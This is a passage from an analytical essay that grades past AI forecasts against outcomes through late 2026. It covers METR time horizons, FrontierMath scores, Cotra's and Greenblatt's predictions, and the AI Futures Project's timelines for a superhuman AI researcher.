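Respondents were roughly right about AI ability, underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, and the starting figure was out of date. But even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year. People who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate about test scores than people who expected it later, so we can't use these scores to judge which group is right about what comes next.

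The table also shows a jump that almost nobody foresaw. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, less than two months after FrontierMath came out, the best score on the test went from 2% to 24%. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, calls o3's results shocking but adds that the model was slow to arrive and disappointing when it did. The score rose by another 17 points over the following year, so forecasters who started from 24% had an easier task than those who answered before the announcement.

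Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a much larger step, to an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Agents reached that length about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely and expected progress to feel relatively steady over the next year. Horizons doubled roughly every 130 days between GPT-5, at a revised 3.6 hours, and November 2026, at about 40 hours. That is close to the 135 days he had measured for 2025. METR changed its tasks in between, so the match is approximate, but his forecast of steady progress was much more accurate than the earlier arguments for a jump.

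Ruthenis had made the opposite mistake about mathematics. In March 2025 he wrote in *A Bear Case* that longer reasoning probably wouldn't lead to mathematics "being solved", and that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would prove misleading or cherry-picked. The Riemann hypothesis and the other results of 2026 count heavily against this. But he was too optimistic about the FrontierMath test, which he mostly expected models to beat by the end of 2025. The best score at that time was 40.7%.

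Ruthenis allowed that he might be wrong about mathematics, in which case his other predictions might fail too. Some of those have held up better. He expected reinforcement learning to help little where answers are hard to check, and models are still weaker at such work, though improving. He also expected GPT-5 to be only a subtle improvement on GPT-4.5. The gap between them is about a year of progress on one scale that combines many tests, although they came out six months apart. But he had said in advance that he would regard gains on tests as meaningless, so this result would not have changed his mind.

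Another sceptic that spring accepted that agents might succeed at METR's eight-hour tasks within 21 months, but expected their performance on real engineering work to lag further and further behind. Agents succeeded at the eight-hour tasks in only about ten months. The predicted lag appeared in the figures Naam drew from OpenAI and Google, and at OpenAI it widened between June and October 2026.

### Cotra's revision in 2026

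Cotra came third among the 421 people in the survey, but most of her test-score forecasts for 2025 were too high, and she predicted combined revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the true figure. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, including a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

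METR's long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours in December, and Cotra added a few hours in case growth had sped up. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

By November the time horizon was about 40 hours, so Cotra's January forecast was too low, and her March forecast looks too high with less than a month to go. The January forecast stayed too close to the older, slower trend, and the March forecast relied on the very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6. Extending the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January would have given about 40 hours for the end of December.

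Her forecasts about particular jobs are also mixed so far. She was about 80% confident that by the end of the year AI would be able to make a basic visual novel, a game told mostly through text and pictures, and about as confident that it would not be able to make a very good one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-year check that used two AI models as graders, judged that AI could probably already make a basic one but clearly could not yet make a very good one.

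### Which forecasts people remember

Successful forecasts get more attention than failed ones. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't notice the essay's date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. OpenAI later hired him, and his record helped make *AI 2027* famous. He may well be unusually good at forecasting, but to judge that we would need to know how many similar essays people wrote in 2021 and forgot. If 421 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 23 of them would get at least eight right.

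The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Forecasters can raise their scores by choosing easy questions, so this 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how surprising the correct forecasts were.

Long essays also contain a mix of claims, and people remember the one that came true. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions from 2024 and rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

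Forecasts of sudden progress are often too vague to score, because phrases like "large jumps" and "the year of agents" can fit many outcomes. In August 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a very powerful kind of AI would be "buildable" by the end of 2026 (*Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*). That date is weeks away, but if no such system appears, a company could still say that it was able to build one and chose not to. Forecasts of test scores are easy to grade, so they make up most of the record, although most people arguing about jumps care more about general ability.

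### The pattern, and the forecast still open

Forecasters who extended a recent trend have been more accurate than those who expected a leap by a certain date. The trend-based forecasts had their largest errors where no useful trend existed, as on the MATH benchmark in 2021, or where the pace was changing, as in early 2026. Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, though forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. They could have avoided many of the underestimates by expecting faster progress, without assuming a jump.

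This record is only modest evidence against a future jump. Someone who predicts "no jump this year" will be right every year until one comes, and five years is a short time to observe something rare. The few surprises that resembled jumps, on MATH and FrontierMath, were in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. No forecaster in the record correctly predicted a date for a jump across most fields.

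The most important open forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which has revised it several times. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the final rise to superintelligence would start in mid-2028 and end in mid-2030 if progress stayed behind their scenario. Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence.

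Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

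Such a surprise could mean that the model was badly wrong, that the estimate is too high, or partly both. METR's range for the speedup was wide. The group also tried several simpler extrapolations, which predicted that the superhuman researcher would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the model that failed. But most of these methods start from the same recent data, much of it from one company, and Cotra's March revision shows how a single noisy result can push a forecast too far.

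This forecast may be difficult to score, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test whether AI can replace them. A reasonable substitute would be to check whether research slows when people stop choosing the experiments. If AI does replace researchers in 2027, the group will have been right about speed. METR or someone with similar access would still have to compare successive models inside the companies, including those they never release, to judge whether progress was sudden or gradual.
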